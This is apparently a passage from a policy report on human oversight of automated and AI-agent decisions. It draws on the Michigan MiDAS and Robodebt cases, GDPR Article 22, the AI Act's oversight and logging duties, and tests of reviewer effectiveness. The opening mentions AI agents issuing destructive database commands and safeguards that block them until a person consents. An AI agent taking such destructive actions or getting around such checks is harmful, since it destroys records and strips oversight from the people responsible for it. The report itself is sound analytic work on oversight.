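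Prisma, which makes database tools, now blocks agents' most destructive commands until a person consents. This works only if the software recognises that a command comes from an agent, and people often approve dangerous commands. Prisma itself argues that it is better to make catastrophic actions impossible. In the claims office, agents should have no way to delete invoices or photographs, because staff would need these records to decide a claim again.

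### When staff have to take over

Staff can decide only 400 claims a week, so halting all the agents adds 9,600 claims to the queue every week. After a two-week halt, staff would need 48 weeks to clear the queue, even if no new claims arrived.

| What the office suspends | Claims left to staff each week | Staff time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| All decisions on handwritten claims | 500 | 125 hours |
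| Refusals of handwritten claims | 120 | 30 hours |

Staff have 100 hours a week, so they can manage only the narrowest suspension, and even that takes almost a third of the time they use to look for other faults. The office can suspend this narrowly only if it knows where the fault lies. If it doesn't, it could return to the agent's previous version, provided the fault began with an update and the supplier still offers the old version.

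Otherwise, the office has to choose which claims will wait. It might decide the most urgent by hand and provisionally pay the smallest, accepting that it won't recover some of the money. A fallback plan that relies only on staff taking over is unrealistic at this volume. The office could switch the agents off for a day to find out how much staff can do.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Two government systems that predate AI agents show how long a fault can continue after people warn about it. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a program that searched for fraud by benefit recipients. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that MiDAS followed fixed rules and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

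When an employer's records didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated a failure to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as deliberate fraud. It also treated certain multiple-choice answers as deliberate fraud, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

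There were several warnings. A consulting company had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the program proposed. One of the agency's lawyers advised against the rules for finding fraud and later testified that this advice "went unheeded", although the court could not establish exactly who had received it. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's findings of misrepresentation.

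The director switched off the automated fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. In a separate opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains why nobody had done so earlier. The director had the authority but testified that she was unaware of any problems, despite critical press coverage. The head of overpayment collection had no power to stop collecting and said she didn't know the error rate. When people called her unit to question a fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

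In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make findings of fraud. The director replied that the regulations contained no such limit. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. The ruling protected the supervisors from having to pay damages, but it did not establish that the fraud findings were accurate.

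Switching off the automated decisions did not immediately stop the collections. In one disputed case, the agency kept taking a claimant's money until July 2016. By December 2016, the state had reviewed some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that the federal government could have withheld 100 million dollars if the state refused to reopen the rest.

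### Why appeals miss most victims

Michigan eventually re-decided the cases of people who had never appealed. The results, reported in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), can be used to estimate how many errors appeals alone would have corrected.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
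|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were reversed, while appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases. Even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings. The reversal rate was high even among cases that an investigator had handled, which may be because staff could apply the same rules as the program.

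In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, without the penalty.

Many people didn't appeal because they didn't know about the finding until the deadline had passed. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes a man whose notices went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. An insurance customer would at least receive the refusal letter, but if it was plausible, they couldn't tell from it that hundreds of others had received the same one. If a tenth of the 720 wrongly refused customers appealed, the office would receive 72 appeals over twelve weeks, or six a week.

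The lawsuit also missed people, because it could include only those from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved a 20-million-dollar settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had switched off the automated decisions more than eight years earlier.

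### Robodebt and the pause that changed too little

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with income. It took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other 13. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so it looks as if the person hid $13,000. Anyone who couldn't disprove the figure received a demand for repayment.

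| When | What officials heard | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Legal advice that averaging did not comply with legislation | Cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015 from a proposal that omitted averaging and the legal problem |
| End of 2016 | Public criticism of its accuracy and legality | Paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it |
| From 2017 | Tribunal rulings against averaging | Neither appealed nor followed them |
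| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's advice that aspects of averaging were unlawful | Stopped raising debts based only on averages |

The first legal advice may not have reached everyone who needed it. The Law Society Journal reports that the Department of Social Services had obtained it independently, while a different department was developing the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) also found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct.

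The department used the January 2017 pause, which could have ended the scheme, to improve how recipients dealt with the system, but it kept the averaging. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the scheme resumed. A claims office that suspends its agents should therefore write down what has to change before they restart, and let someone outside the claims team see the original evidence of the fault.

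Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. The Canberra Times reports that another 114 tribunal decisions had accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that these had not considered the relevant law. According to The New Daily (2023), a manager responsible for appeals told the commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is 250 a week, which is too many for one manager. But a small team could have sorted them by the reason for each ruling and passed on those that challenged averaging.

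The departments had no system for doing this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies give senior staff a quarterly report on trends in tribunal decisions and how often the tribunal overturns the agency's decisions. Three months is too long for an office that makes 10,000 decisions a week, because a fault could affect hundreds of customers between reports. Six successful appeals in one week over handwritten receipts should be enough to start a search for similar cases.

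### Finding and reopening the affected cases

The cause of the fault determines which claims the office searches for. If the fault came with an update, the office needs every claim decided by that model version. If staff forgot to enter a new excess, it needs every claim under that version of the policy. If a database held the wrong address for a repair shop, it needs every claim that used the entry. All these searches rely on fields in the action log.

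A first batch of corrected cases can help identify a shared cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the determinations it had reversed by May that year, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. AI agents are less consistent than fixed rules, so the office should start with a broad search and check a random sample of claims just outside it, including some from before the update.

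For the handwritten receipts, the search would return 1,440 refusals (120 a week for twelve weeks), half of them wrong. Re-deciding all of them from the original documents would take 360 hours. Staff would finish in just over seven weeks if they spent half their review capacity on this, or 200 claims a week.

Australia avoided individual reviews by setting to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. This was quick, and it made sense because the method itself was unlawful. The insurer has less reason to pay all 1,440 claims. If the average claim is 180 euros, it would spend about 130,000 euros on the 720 claims it had correctly refused. Re-deciding all 1,440 would cost less than 9,000 euros at 6 euros a review. Paying every claim would be easier to justify if the original documents were missing.

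During a review, the office should not collect money from the people concerned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency stop recovering disputed debts unless the law expressly allows it. In the Michigan Supreme Court case, Grant Bauserman had protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the state agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it declared its findings void and returned the money.

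A correction notice can fail to reach people in the same way as the original decision. In another Michigan case, the agency mailed a new decision to an old address, and the letter came back undelivered. The claims office should try more than one means of contact, and pay customers without making them apply. Customers who paid for the repair themselves may also be owed interest or the cost of a loan. Some corrections involve no payment. Michigan owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals it had made by May 2017. The other people were owed no refund, often because the agency had not yet collected anything from them, but they still needed it to withdraw the accusation of fraud.

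The office can also use the re-decided claims to judge whether the agents can restart. It can run the corrected agent on the same 1,440 claims in a test system and compare its answers with the staff's. It should withhold several hundred of these claims from whoever repairs the agent, because a repair that fits only the known cases may fail on new handwritten receipts.

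## What the law counts as human oversight

Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled, so a person's name on a decision is weak evidence that anyone considered it. Laws on automated decisions have to distinguish real involvement from a formality. The test under EU data protection law is whether a person was really involved in each individual decision, while the test under the EU's AI Act is whether people can oversee the system, so an office can pass one and fail the other.

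### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the rule applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or significantly affects the person.

Refusing a 190-euro phone claim may well meet the third condition despite the small sum. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines revised in 2018, counted an effect on someone's rights under a contract as a legal effect, and an insurance policy is a contract.

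Under the same guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if customers don't invoke it. *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, by the law firm TLT, lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it.

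An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let customers reach a person, give their side and contest the decision. The claims office would probably argue that automation is necessary because it has too few staff to review every claim by hand. A court might not agree that the expense of hiring more makes automation necessary.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision.

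The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that bank staff took part, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, OQ would have had to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

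The ruling could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to insurers, and perhaps to an agent's recommendation within one office. But the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, and it did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". Even a careful reviewer would agree with a very accurate system almost every time.

The claims office can learn more from how often staff overturn proposed refusals than from how often they agree with the agent overall. Suppose an agent proposes 900 payments and 100 refusals, and staff accept all the payments but overturn 20 of the refusals. They agree with the agent 98% of the time, even though they overturn one refusal in five.

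### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with an explicit test. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Scoring how likely a customer is to commit fraud clearly involves profiling, while subtracting an excess from an invoice involves little or none.

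The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts. It also makes automation easier to justify than under EU law. An insurer can generally automate significant decisions if it informs customers and lets them comment, reach a person and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A UK office could therefore automate most phone claims openly and would have little reason to pretend that someone had reviewed them.

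### Which routine decisions the AI Act covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. Most of the routine decisions discussed so far are not on that list.

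| Routine decision | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone insurance claim, shop refund or password reset | No | Not listed |
| Health-insurance claim | No, according to draft guidelines | Checking a claim is different from assessing or pricing a person's risk |
| Health-insurance premium | Yes | The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Public welfare benefit | Yes | The list includes granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming essential benefits |
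| Consumer loan | Yes | The list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness |
| Ranking claims staff by performance | Yes | The list includes monitoring and evaluating workers |

The last row means an insurer could avoid the high-risk rules for the agents that refuse claims, but not for an AI system that rates the people reviewing those refusals.

The exclusion of health claims comes from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026. The Commission accepts that a claims system might affect how people benefit from their health insurance, but distinguishes this from deciding whom to insure and at what price. That distinction follows the wording of the list, though a patient whose insurer won't pay for an operation may not find it very convincing. The draft isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative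 interpretation.

A system stays on the list even if a person is involved. Providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural task, preparatory work, improving work a person has already completed, or detecting patterns in past decisions. Sorting benefit applications into fixed folders might qualify, but labelling evidence as "useful" or "less useful" would not, because it influences the assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

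The Commission's draft also treats cooperating agents as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by having one agent summarise a benefit application, another score it and a third write the refusal.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same agent could handle phone claims or welfare applications. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider's intended purpose determines the classification. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. An organisation that repurposes an ordinary agent for a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties.

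Simple software can fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. Michigan's MiDAS followed fixed rules, so a similar program in Europe might not be covered, even if it decided people's benefits. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and could still apply.

### Duties on oversight and logging

The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

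- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

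The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks and insurers can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already set by financial services law.

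The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems the law doesn't list the fields to record. Only remote biometric identification systems have a detailed minimum list, which includes the identity of the people who verified a result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page. A benefits agency could therefore keep a detailed log of its AI agents without recording who reviewed a refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient because many failures arise from how people delegate work and oversee it.

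Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months of logs would cover the twelve-week fault in handwritten claims, but Michigan's automated fraud findings continued for about 22 months. An agency that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost most of the records it needed to correct those findings.

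### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applied at the end of 2026, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed them. The same amendment widened access to sensitive data for detecting bias.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

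According to the law, the delay happened because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The Commission had proposed tying the start to when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas explains.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If replacing an AI agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, most agents will probably lose the exemption quickly, because developers often release new models.

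Every organisation that uses AI, including the claims office, has a weaker duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendment, it no longer has to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

### Health-insurance denials in the United States

There is an unusually clear record of formal review at the US health insurer Cigna. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna system compared diagnoses with lists of approved tests and procedures. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

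That comes to about 100 hours, the same time the claims office needs for 400 careful reviews. The doctors can't have read the patients' files in 1.2 seconds. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and operated after patients had received treatment. Many of the denials may have been correct, because comparing two codes is simple. If so, they were correct because of the software, and the doctors' signatures added almost nothing.

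Several American rules require a qualified person to decide whether treatment is medically necessary:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, private plans used mainly by older people | A physician or other suitable professional must review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it |
| California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025 | An AI tool may not deny care on grounds of medical necessity; a licensed professional must decide, considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
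| Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review the denial personally, use independent judgment and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

These rules are more specific than Article 14 about who decides and, in California, what that person must consider. None sets a minimum review time. They also don't cover denials unrelated to medical necessity, such as those for a lapsed policy, and state insurance laws generally don't bind employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

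### Three kinds of reviewer

Suppose a reviewer signs 300 proposed refusals an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Under the GDPR and the UK test, these decisions would probably still count as automated, especially if she almost never disagrees with the proposals. She might have real authority and good training, but she has too little time to use either. The AI Act is less clear. If the system were high-risk, a regulator could argue that she lacked the "necessary support", while the organisation could point to her training and her override button. Under the American rules, a clinician would have signed every denial, so the dispute would be over whether the clinician had considered the patient's case.

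A second reviewer spends ten minutes on each refusal but sees only the agent's summary. If the summary leaves out a letter from the customer, she can't correct the omission, however carefully she reads. This arrangement falls short of the European guidelines, which expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. It would also make it hard for her to notice malfunctions, which Article 14 requires her to be able to do. In California, it would fail unless the summary contained the patient's relevant clinical history. These conclusions could change if she could open the original documents and regularly did so.

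In the third arrangement, a team each week re-decides 400 randomly chosen claims that the agents have already settled, and approves none in advance. Data protection law would treat all 10,000 decisions as automated, including the 400, because the team wasn't involved when the agents made them. The insurer would need one of the exceptions in the EU, and safeguards for customers in both the EU and the UK. American rules that require a clinician to decide each medical-necessity denial would prohibit this arrangement.

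If the system were high-risk, the audit team could still satisfy the AI Act, provided it could also monitor the agents, reverse their decisions and stop them. It would probably learn more about the agents' errors than the reviewer who signs 300 refusals an hour. But it can't give each customer a human decision. An office that wants both could audit random decisions and give every refused customer the right to have a person decide the claim again from the original documents.

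### Awareness of bias or proof of oversight

Critics of the AI Act object that people can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has.

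*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) sets out the main arguments for human oversight. People may correct the system's errors, can answer for decisions in a way that software can't, and can respond to individual circumstances. In the claims office, a person might waive a reporting deadline for a customer whose phone broke during an assault. Corrêa and colleagues recognise that overseers may lack the time or knowledge to challenge the system. They find that the Act only partly supports these aims. One reason is that it has no rules on how long someone may spend overseeing a system.

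Accountability is the strongest of these arguments because it holds even if the reviewer catches few errors. A named person with authority gives customers and regulators someone to question, and people with the right to contest a decision can get errors corrected that the reviewer missed. But appeals helped only a small share of the people wrongly accused in Michigan, and a reviewer who never had time to read the files may take the blame.

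Defenders can also point to the law's flexibility. Someone supervising a self-driving car has to stay alert for long periods, while someone reviewing loan applications may need training in ethics, so one detailed rule would suit neither very well. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation could claim afterwards that its approach had been the best available.

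Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could ask for evidence of that. The critics therefore slightly overstate their case if they mean that results don't matter under the Act. But the Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. For example, it doesn't set the share of errors that reviewers have to catch.

### Testing whether oversight is effective

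Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The checklist takes little effort and can expose obvious gaps, but the reviewer who signs 300 refusals an hour could pass every item.

The alternative is to test people at work. Overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. Researchers could also compare different displays, training or working conditions. Such tests take money and expertise, and results from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

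The review time a test needs depends heavily on the standard. If reviewers catch 18 of 24 planted errors (75%), as in the earlier example, that is good evidence that they catch more than half of such errors, and the 24 reviews take only six hours. But it isn't enough to show that they catch at least 70%. To show that, the office would need about 288 planted errors if reviewers kept catching 75%, which would take 72 of its 100 weekly review hours. The test would also need correct decisions, both to hide the errors and to check whether reviewers reverse decisions that were right.

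A modest threshold therefore seems practical even for a small office, but a demanding one might be practical only for large organisations or for offices that share tests. Fairness is harder to test because experts may disagree about which outcome is fair, leaving no agreed answer to plant.

It is also unclear how often organisations should repeat these tests. Langer and colleagues mention that they might be repeated after software updates or staff changes. An office that updates its agents every month could hardly repeat the 72-hour test each time, but it could run the six-hour version and use the longer one only after major changes.

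Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for that bias. In 2025, standards bodies were still working on standards for human oversight, including ISO/IEC 42105. If the final versions require only training records and a stop button, organisations will have little legal reason to measure how well their reviewers catch errors.
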